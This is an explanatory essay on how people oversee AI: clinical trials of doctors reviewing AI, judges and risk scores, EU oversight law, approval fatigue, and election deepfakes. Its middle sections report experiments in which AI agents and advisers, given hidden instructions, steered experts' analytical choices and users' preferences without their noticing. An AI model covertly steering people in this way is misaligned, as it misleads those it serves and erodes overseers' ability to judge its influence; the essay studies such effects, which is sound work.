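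Four writers in the medical journal JAMA, led by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, argued in August 2026 that doctors who oversee AI will soon make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their case. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did not beat AI alone. They also cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. Two of the four writers have business interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

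According to the essay, most of this evidence comes from simulated cases. A written case gives the doctor and the AI the same tidy facts, while a doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient. Review by doctors can still improve an AI that is more accurate than they are. For example, a reviewer with a break-even point of 93% improves on a 90% accurate AI even if that reviewer is right only 80% of the time alone. On average, though, such pairings are less accurate than the AI alone, so a hospital that expects its doctors to be an exception should measure whether their overrides improve accuracy.

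### Heart sounds with a failing AI

Human review is supposed to be most valuable when an AI system breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

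Participants were 81% accurate on the first ten recordings, below the AI's 90%, so they must have rejected at least 9.5% of its correct answers. On the last ten, every AI recommendation was wrong, and participants corrected 58% of them, so their accuracy fell to 58%. Anyone who realized the AI was always wrong on these recordings could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer each time.

Half of the participants had to give an answer before seeing the AI's, a technique known as cognitive forcing. It is meant to make people less inclined to adopt a machine's answer, because they have already thought about the case. But on the last ten recordings, this group was 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. Although the cognitive forcing group's initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, participants became less confident in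 them and changed right answers to wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants blamed themselves when they disagreed with an AI that they believed to be 96% accurate.

When asked an open question afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when they were asked directly about changes in the system.

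A real malfunctioning AI would rarely be wrong every time, and the last ten recordings also came with mismatched pictures of the sound, which may have confused participants. They had no patient to examine and no colleague to ask. But they weren't tired or in a hurry, and they had only 40 recordings in which to become complacent.

### Doctors with wrong advice from ChatGPT

Qazi and co-authors ran two trials on the effect of wrong advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the first, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got its real recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three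 of the six cases.

Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with the real advice and 73.3% with the altered advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, doctors who got wrong advice were right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong.

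Qazi and co-authors attribute the loss to automation bias, but this is open to dispute because all the doctors had access to AI advice. In Campagner and colleagues' scheme, automation bias means that a person who would have been right alone adopts the machine's wrong answer. If these doctors would have got 62% of the hard cases right without help, the wrong advice did not lower their accuracy, and the gap between the groups shows only how much the right advice helped.

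A 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues gives a rough idea of how doctors do alone. American doctors without AI scored a median of 74% on written cases, about the same as the Pakistani doctors when half of their advice was wrong. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, and GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. But these were different doctors in a different country, so the comparison can't establish automation bias. The heart-sound experiment is better evidence of it, because half of its participants recorded their own answers first and then abandoned correct ones.

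Whether or not the advice misled the doctors, about four in ten wrong recommendations ended in a wrong diagnosis, despite the doctors' training. For a hospital, the dispute matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the advice misled the doctors, they need to trust it less, and if they couldn't have solved the cases anyway, they need better advice.

In the second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which were deliberately wrong in three cases. To test a remedy for automation bias, the researchers also showed half of the doctors how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, along with a score and a coloured traffic light that rated each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

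Qazi and co-authors present this as a way to preserve clinical judgment, but the ratings were the average verdict of three other language models. A doctor who saw a red light may have thought harder about the case, or may just have deferred to three AIs instead of one. A further trial in which some of the lights were deliberately wrong could distinguish these explanations. Under either one, the doctors did better when the lights indicated which recommendations to doubt.

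### Judges and risk scores

U.S. courts have used statistical risk scores for years, and their records show how judges override an algorithm when the consequences are real. The scores are much simpler than a language model, but a judge who sees one is in a similar position to a doctor who sees an AI's recommendation.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommends release or detention based on the risk of misconduct, and the judge can overrule it. The judges' accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use what happened when lenient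 judges released defendants to learn something about how those detained by strict judges would have behaved.

In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' override decisions were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic events.

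Whether people improve on an algorithm may depend on which people are reviewing it. A court could in principle let its best judges override the algorithm's score freely and require the others to follow it, although giving judges unequal powers would be hard to defend politically. It could more easily tell all judges how their overrides turned out. At present, a judge who wrongly detains someone gets no sign of the mistake, because the detained defendant has no chance to prove the judge wrong.

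In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges receive a score for the risk that a convicted person will reoffend. Judges used the scores, giving longer sentences than before to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

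Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend. These decisions look like errors if they are treated as predictions of crime, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. The algorithm measured only risk, while the judges also weighed guilt, so a judge who overruled it hadn't necessarily misjudged the risk. Sentencing decisions can't be checked against a set of correct answers, so a reviewer's c and o are undefined until someone decides what counts as a mistake.

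### Rare disasters and broken legs

Average accuracy counts all errors equally, which is the weakest part of the case against review. With the 98% accurate AI from the earlier example, a reviewer who corrects 8 errors in every 1,000 cases and introduces about 29 lowers accuracy. Review is still worthwhile if the errors caught are on average more than 3.7 times as harmful as those introduced. For example, a doctor who catches a heart attack that the AI missed may save a life, while one who wrongly overrules an all-clear may only cause an unnecessary blood test.

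This works only if reviewers catch the serious errors. They may notice absurd errors, such as a tenfold overdose, more easily than average ones. But a dangerous error can also look ordinary, and in the heart-sound experiment participants missed 42% of the errors when the AI had failed completely. Reviewers can also cause disasters themselves, for example by dismissing a correct warning.

People may also know things that the AI doesn't. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it, however good its record. A doctor may know that a patient isn't taking the prescribed pills, and a benefits referee may know that an employer's records are unreliable.

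Meehl nevertheless worried that people would see "broken legs", or exceptions to a prediction, where there were none. According to Campagner and colleagues, when an AI is generally better than its reviewer, the two together can beat the AI alone only if the reviewer identifies real exceptions more often than imaginary ones. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that roughly one judge in ten could do this. A reviewer who knows a fact the AI lacks can type it in, which would often be better than overruling the AI.

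### Sending only doubtful cases to people

An AI system can decide the cases where its confidence is high and pass only the rest to a person. Suppose the 98% accurate AI marks 100 of its 1,000 cases as doubtful. It is right in 85 of those and in 895 of the other 900. The reviewer, who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 3% of right answers, would correct 6 errors in the doubtful cases and spoil between 2 and 3 right answers. That would raise overall accuracy to about 98.3%. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would lower it to 95.9% and take ten times as much work.

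Accuracy improves because the AI is only 85% accurate on the doubtful cases, below the reviewer's break-even point of 93%. A reviewer with a tenth of the workload can also spend longer on each case, which might raise c. But cases that are hard for an AI may also be hard for people, which would lower c.

Moehring favours an arrangement like this where an AI is highly confident. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* describes a way to pick out the doubtful cases in heart ultrasound. The AI models tended to give normal results when an image was noisy or unusual, even if the heart was pumping weakly. A separate check flagged the records where errors were likely. When the AI gave no estimates for those records, its remaining estimates were more accurate overall.

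In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, which included more than 100,000 women, compared this with an arrangement in which an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and only the riskiest went to two radiologists. The rest went to one, so a person still read every mammogram. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI-supported arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual one, and that radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The radiologists could also see what the AI had marked as suspicious, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from routing mammograms by risk.

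Routing does not catch errors that the AI makes confidently. In the example above, five wrong answers out of 900 go out unreviewed. If the system malfunctions, its confidence scores may also be wrong, and the number of unreviewed errors could grow without any more cases reaching a reviewer. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to notice a malfunction, because they can compare thousands of cases. If the share of patients in whom an AI finds a murmur suddenly drops from one in ten to one in fifty, the change is obvious in the monthly totals, but a doctor who sees three of those patients would have no reason to suspect anything.

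## When a person approves what an AI proposes, who has decided?

When the evidence in a benefits appeal is evenly balanced, two competent referees can reach opposite rulings without either making a mistake. If a referee defers to the AI's choice in such a case, counting errors won't reveal it. The deference still affects who wins, so the person who signs the ruling may not be the one who decides which side it favors.

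### A coin flip behind each choice

The most direct test of this is *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty professional analysts, who specialise in working out cause and effect from data, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to extend the service to all its farms if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, and to end it otherwise.

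The board hadn't defined productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the four choices that this and other gaps left to the analysts. They could measure crops per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms after adjusting for their differences, or compare how much each group of farms had changed over time. They could estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more.

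An expert could defend either option each time, but the options don't serve everyone equally. If the service helps large farms but not small ones, giving large farms more weight will make it look better.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. A fifth coin flip determined whether the agent would favour extending or ending the service. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

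On the four analytical choices, the analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence from the agent, they would have matched it about half the time, because a coin toss decided which option it favoured. The trial's main statistical result, an effect of 72 percentage points, is the difference between the roughly 86% of analysts who chose an option when the agent favoured it and the roughly 14% who chose it when the agent favoured the other.

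The 72 is a better measure of influence than the 86. If the agent settles 72 out of 100 choices and the analysts make the other 28 without regard to it, half of those 28 will match the agent's side by luck, which brings the matches to 86. The Chinese news report *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026) therefore counts lucky matches as control when its headline says that AI controlled 86% of the experts' key decisions.

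Even analysts who had already taken a position switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says this was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed, so only about 7% switched in that case. Usually, though, the analyst had not yet taken a position. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its view first in 77% of the decisions, and that in 39% of them the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

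### The final recommendation

The agent had much less direct effect on whether analysts recommended extending the service. The fifth coin flip shifted their recommendations by 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's preference made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 7% of such trials. Researchers conventionally require less than 5%, so the effect was not statistically significant. That doesn't show that the agent had no effect, because the trial had only 50 recommendations to compare, one per analyst, but 200 analytical choices, four per analyst.

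The agent may also have influenced the recommendation earlier. According to 新智元, each analytical choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. If the service raised crops per hectare by 6% but crops per unit of cost by only 1%, an analyst whom the agent had persuaded to measure crops per hectare would find a gain well above the board's threshold and could then recommend extending the service without further encouragement.

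Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the coin flips on the four analytical choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 72-point effect, but it fits the way the task worked. When a reviewer checks only the last step, earlier choices may already have mostly determined the decision.

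### Whose idea was it?

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. No analyst guessed that someone had assigned the agent its views. KIberblick adds that analysts who had always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

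These answers don't prove that the analysts deceived themselves. People who justify a choice usually give their reasons, not where they learned them, and an analyst who got the same argument from a textbook might not have mentioned the textbook either. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions correctly. Their sense of owning the recommendation has some basis too, since the agent had the least direct influence on it. But a client who read only their explanations would have been unlikely to notice how much came from the agent.

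Experts were bad at reporting what influenced their decisions long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, recounts a study in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price swayed both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted it, while most of the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the property's features and their own judgment.

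In Anthropic's trial, too, experience, education and self-rated skill did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家, although a trial of 50 people could easily miss a modest difference. Expertise seems to help more when an answer can be wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent on a company's hiring test for data scientists. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to finish less so that they could break the task down and check the agent's work. An expert can recognise an invalid method, but both methods in Anthropic's trial were valid.

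### Limits of the trial

The cooperative and its data were invented, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. People who know the farms and will have to live with the result might insist on their own view more often.

The researchers also told the agent to take a side. An ordinary agent might present both options more evenly, which would probably reduce its influence, but it still might not be neutral. Without instructions, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

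The researchers publicly registered their plan of analysis only after the first 17 analysts had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result, and it does this less well once data are coming in. A different analysis could hardly make a 72-point effect disappear, but it might move a borderline result, such as the 17-point one, to either side of the threshold. The trial also had no human advisers for comparison, so it can't show that analysts defer more to AI than they would to a persuasive colleague.

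The analysts who used AI did much better in other respects. IT之家 reports that 6% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without AI, and that their median time was 65 minutes, compared with 90. According to 新智元, the group without AI was 11 people who had chosen not to use it. The gap is too wide to be luck, even with so few people, but those 11 may have differed from the others in skill or in how seriously they took the task.

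If AI caused even half of that improvement, the cooperative would get a much sounder analysis but lose some of the independent judgment it was paying for. AI would have eased a human limit on quality, and the agent would have taken over part of directing the work.

### Is deference a failure?

An analyst who accepts the agent's choice between two defensible options has not made an error. The agent may know more about farm economics than a newcomer does, and an hour spent weighing hectares and costs might lead to a choice no better than a random one. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that research on relying too much or too little on AI assumes a right answer to check against. These choices don't have one, so nobody can say how often the analysts should have agreed with the agent.

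The coin flip determined which argument each analyst heard, and the analyst usually accepted it. The agent may simply have persuaded them, as advisers are meant to do, but they were like a judge who hears only one side's lawyer. Such a judge may follow every point carefully, but the verdict will depend largely on which side the judge heard.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished people who opt for a future, knowing what they are giving up, from people who drift into one. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that AI can make drifting look like opting, because it may have framed one path as the sensible one by the time the person accepts it. Ji is concerned with decisions that shape a life, such as choosing a career, which matter far more than an analyst's choice of crop measure. Still, the 39% of decisions in which analysts neither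 took a position nor asked about alternatives look much more like drifting than opting.

Deference matters more when many people defer to the same model. If two analysts each made four choices between two options, independently and favoring neither option, they would agree on all four one time in 16. If each instead followed a shared default 86% of the time, they would agree on all four about one time in three. A board that commissioned several reports might then take their agreement as confirmation, even though much of it came from the same model. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus. The calculation assumes that a model's ordinary defaults are as persuasive as the preferences assigned in the trial, which may not be true.

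It also matters whether the adviser has an interest in the outcome. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and they shifted users' preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Most users still found them helpful. In the emotional decisions, 86.5% called one of these advisers helpful, compared with 87.2% for a neutral one.

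People can't tell from their impression of an adviser when it is safe to defer. A farmer who follows an honest agronomist on an unimportant detail loses nothing. The same habit harms the farmer if the adviser works for a fertiliser company, and the farmer may not notice the difference.

In a case like the cooperative's, an analyst who defers to the AI mainly fails the board, which never learned there was a choice to make. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under the alternatives. He suggests adding an instruction to the file a coding agent reads before it starts work, telling the agent to spell out each choice and why an analyst might make it differently. Four two-way choices give only 16 combinations, so an agent could also run all of them and report how many clear the board's threshold. The board could then say what it means by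 productivity.

### When does the law say that a machine decided?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan online is a standard example. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

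The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) expect the vast majority of AI systems to fall outside these protections because a human plays some part. The European guidelines discussed earlier partly close this gap by treating a decision as automated when the person merely applies the machine's result as a matter of routine. That would cover a referee who signs drafts without reading them, but it would be hard to apply to Anthropic's analysts, who spent about an hour on the task and could have rejected any suggestion.

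In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

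The Court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have no one to get an explanation from. The bank usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency could say it had made no decision.

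The ruling treats whoever determines the outcome in practice as the decision-maker, even if someone else signs the decision. By the same reasoning, the vendor of a tool that drafts benefits rulings might be making decisions if officials almost always sign the drafts. But the Court was ruling on credit scores, and it set no percentage above which reliance on a score counts as "drawing strongly" on it. Article 22 also protects only the individuals a decision is about, so it would not help a cooperative whose analyst had deferred to an agent.

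### The duty to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications among the high-risk uses. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, known as automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

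These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin for uses like these in August 2026, but the EU amended the law that year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards for high-risk systems are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

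McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly how companies should provide this oversight or how anyone will enforce it. The missing standards should answer part of that complaint, but they can't easily address deference, because Article 14 is about what overseers are able to do. Anthropic's analysts could interpret the agent's output and override it at any time, but they mostly agreed with it.

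### Does oversight make bad tools acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. In a 2022 paper he examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that the policies depend on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people mostly can't do. In a passage quoted by Wilson and colleagues, he adds that the policies also "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms" because they make the tools look safe.

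Legislators might refuse to let a tool decide benefit claims because it is wrong in 20% of cases. The agency then proposes the same tool as an adviser, with an official making every decision. If the officials correct one in ten of the tool's wrong answers and never overturn a correct one, the error rate falls only to 18%. Requiring an official's decision has reduced the errors slightly, but it has also let the agency use a tool that the legislators had rejected.

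How often this happens depends on what agencies would do without such rules. Some might abandon the tool, as Green hopes, while others might let it decide alone. Green is also more pessimistic about overseers than the evidence now supports, since some of the judges and endoscopists described earlier did improve on their algorithms. But his remedy doesn't depend on all reviewers being bad. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and get public approval for both before it starts.

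Wilson and colleagues call language about humans in the loop "humanwashing" when it makes a system sound safer than it is. They describe a legal incentive for it in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could have reduced its exposure to lawsuits by saying a person was in the loop, without saying what that person did. The EU has since withdrawn the proposal.

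### Blame without control

The person who approves an AI's proposals may also take the blame when something goes wrong. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this role. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

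One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve had moved, so the operators believed it was shut. They then made things worse by reducing the flow of emergency cooling water. The operators made a mistake, but other people had designed the display that misled them.

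In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's self-driving system was in control, and that this system did not alert the driver when she needed to brake. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

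The driver had some control, because she might have braked in time if she had been watching the road. But her share of the blame was much larger than her share of the decisions that made the crash possible. Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, which is to watch a machine work almost perfectly for hours and then react within seconds.

The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes the opposite problem, a "responsibility gap" in which no human is clearly answerable for an AI agent's errors. An institution can formally close that gap by putting someone's name on the output, but if that person can't really check it, the institution has created a moral crumple zone. The SCHUFA ruling suggests a fairer solution because it places legal duties on the company whose score determines the outcome.

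### Approval fatigue

Even a reviewer with real authority gets tired. AI agents often ask permission before they edit a file or run a command, and Mitchell and colleagues describe how people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. The Substack newsletter mvidmar reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and that Anthropic stopped asking for these approvals by default in August 2026.

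That figure, like a referee's record of never changing a draft, is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Measuring fatigue would require knowing how many of the dangerous requests people approved, and whether that number rose during the session.

Reviewers can also hand the reviewing to another AI. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade ChatGPT's answers lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

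Mitchell and colleagues worry that approvals from tired reviewers will shape future agents, because developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If a tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly, training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careless approval more likely. People would then influence the technology's direction through inattention rather than through what they wanted. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility that nobody has measured.

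They also argue that overseeing AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. Some of their evidence is only loosely related to oversight, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

### Which remedies work?

Mitchell and colleagues sort their proposed remedies into six groups:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer records a decision before seeing the AI's |
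| Decision design | The agent asks for approval only where human judgment matters |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the output |

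Their paper argues for this package without testing it, but experiments have tested some of its parts, with mixed results for deciding first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced their reliance on wrong answers, although people liked these designs less. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, doctors and students who answered first did worse than the others once the AI had failed completely. Anthropic's trial suggests that having a view beforehand gives limited protection, since analysts gave theirs up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Writing the view down would at least leave a record that the AI had changed someone's mind.

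Automated checks, a form of decision design, have some support from the trial described earlier, in which doctors did better when coloured lights warned them about doubtful advice from ChatGPT. The same researchers' first trial can't show whether training helped, because every doctor in it had taken a course on AI.

Airports have planted errors for years by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, which lets managers measure how many each screener catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors should get a break or retraining. They also propose two new kinds of monitoring, which would track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. They acknowledge that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people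 can learn to game it. For example, a reviewer whose manager tracks time per case can leave the file open without reading it.

Most of these remedies catch mistakes better than they reveal deference, because nobody can plant an error where both answers are defensible. An office could plant a preference instead, as Anthropic's researchers did. It could take closed appeals in which the evidence was evenly balanced, have the AI draft a ruling for each side, and give each referee one of the two drafts at random, without affecting the real claimants. If most referees sign whichever draft they receive, the office will know that the outcomes of its close cases depend on the AI's draft.

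## Is false and synthetic content limited by supply or by demand?

A benefits referee has to deal with every draft the software produces, but readers, voters and listeners can ignore most of what AI makes. Their demand can therefore also be the limiting factor. If nobody wants more false news than they already get, making it cheaper to produce won't change how much of it they read.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made this argument in *Misinformation reloaded*, against warnings that generative AI would soon overwhelm the truth with cheap, convincing falsehoods. They were forecasting from older research on how people use media, because there had been little opportunity for AI-generated content to flood an election. They wrote that time would tell whether the alarm was justified.

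### The forecast

People warned that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each person. Simon and colleagues thought all three effects would be modest at best.

Some argue that more misinformation matters only if it is scarce or if people want more than they can find. Neither seems to be true. False stories are plentiful and, unlike much good journalism, free, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small group of very active users does most of the reading. They have no special access to false stories, but they tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Attention is also limited, so a new false story mostly competes with old ones.

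Photo-editing software could produce convincing fakes long before AI, and people who spread falsehoods often don't bother to make them. The large majority of people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and wouldn't see better fakes anyway. AI can also help reputable journalists. Suppose someone reads 50 reliable articles for every false one. If AI makes reliable articles 10% more appealing, that person reads five more of them. False articles would have to become 500% more appealing to gain five readings as well. Simon and colleagues estimate that the increase in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger for false articles than for reliable ones. But this arithmetic compares how much true and false content people read, not how much harm it does, and five extra accurate articles about football don't make up for five false ones about a vaccine.

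They pointed out that AI makes it cheaper to write a message tailored to a particular voter but not to get it in front of that voter. Studies of targeted political advertising had found small effects. They added that language models held no information about individual users, but assistants now often draw on a user's earlier conversations. In a footnote, they set aside the possibility that chatbots could befriend people and then mislead them, because it was still speculative.

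Most of their evidence came from rich democracies with competitive news media, and they acknowledged that AI might do more damage elsewhere. The argument also has the same problem as Toyama's account of latent desires. If the only evidence of demand is what people consumed, demand can explain any result. A proper test needs a case where supply rises sharply and someone measures how the audience responds.

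### Seventy-eight deepfakes

Kapoor and Narayanan had made a similar forecast, and the 2024 elections gave them a chance to check it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they went through WIRED magazine's collection of known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and sorted all 78 cases by whether anyone had intended to deceive.

Of the 78 cases, 39 were not deceptive, including most of the campaign material. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to speak to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. Four of the other cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Excluding those, 39 of 74 cases were not deceptive.

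Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making the content in any of the 39 deceptive cases without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The News Literacy Project, which tracked misinformation about the US election, found seven times as many simple edits, known as cheap fakes, as AI-generated items. In one cheap fake from India, someone cut the word "not" from a recording of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

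They concluded that people look for claims that fit what they already believe, and that such claims don't need to look good. The two most prominent false stories before the US vote support this. One claimed that immigrants were eating pets, and the other was about the government's hurricane relief. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI didn't drive the spread of either story.

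The best-known deceptive case was a phone call in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, its maker needed 20 minutes and $1 to create the audio. The consultant who ordered it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the tactic.

The punishment suggests another explanation for the small number of deceptive fakes. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because they fear legal trouble and damage to their reputations. It criticises Simon and colleagues, and Kapoor and Narayanan, for concentrating on quality, cost and distribution, which it regards as technological determinism. If it is right, producers' restraint is part of the limit. That would be less reassuring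 than a limit on demand, because a foreign intelligence service doesn't have to worry about an American fine.

### What a list of known fakes can't show

A fake gets onto a list when somebody notices it and a journalist writes about it. Lists can therefore miss the most successful fakes, which nobody would recognise, and those that circulate in private message groups. Kapoor and Narayanan found the total of 78 surprisingly low, but they acknowledge that many cases may be missing.

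Researchers could estimate some of the missing cases by comparing lists. The German Marshall Fund collected 133 election deepfakes over a somewhat longer period than WIRED, which collected 78. If 39 of WIRED's cases were also on the Fund's list, that would suggest the Fund had found about half of all cases, for a total of about 266. This estimate assumes the two groups searched independently. They probably read the same news reports, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

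A list also gives every case the same weight, whether ten people saw it or ten million. Sorting cases by intent leaves out unintended errors. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong election date, the case counts as non-deceptive, even if the voter misses the election as a result.

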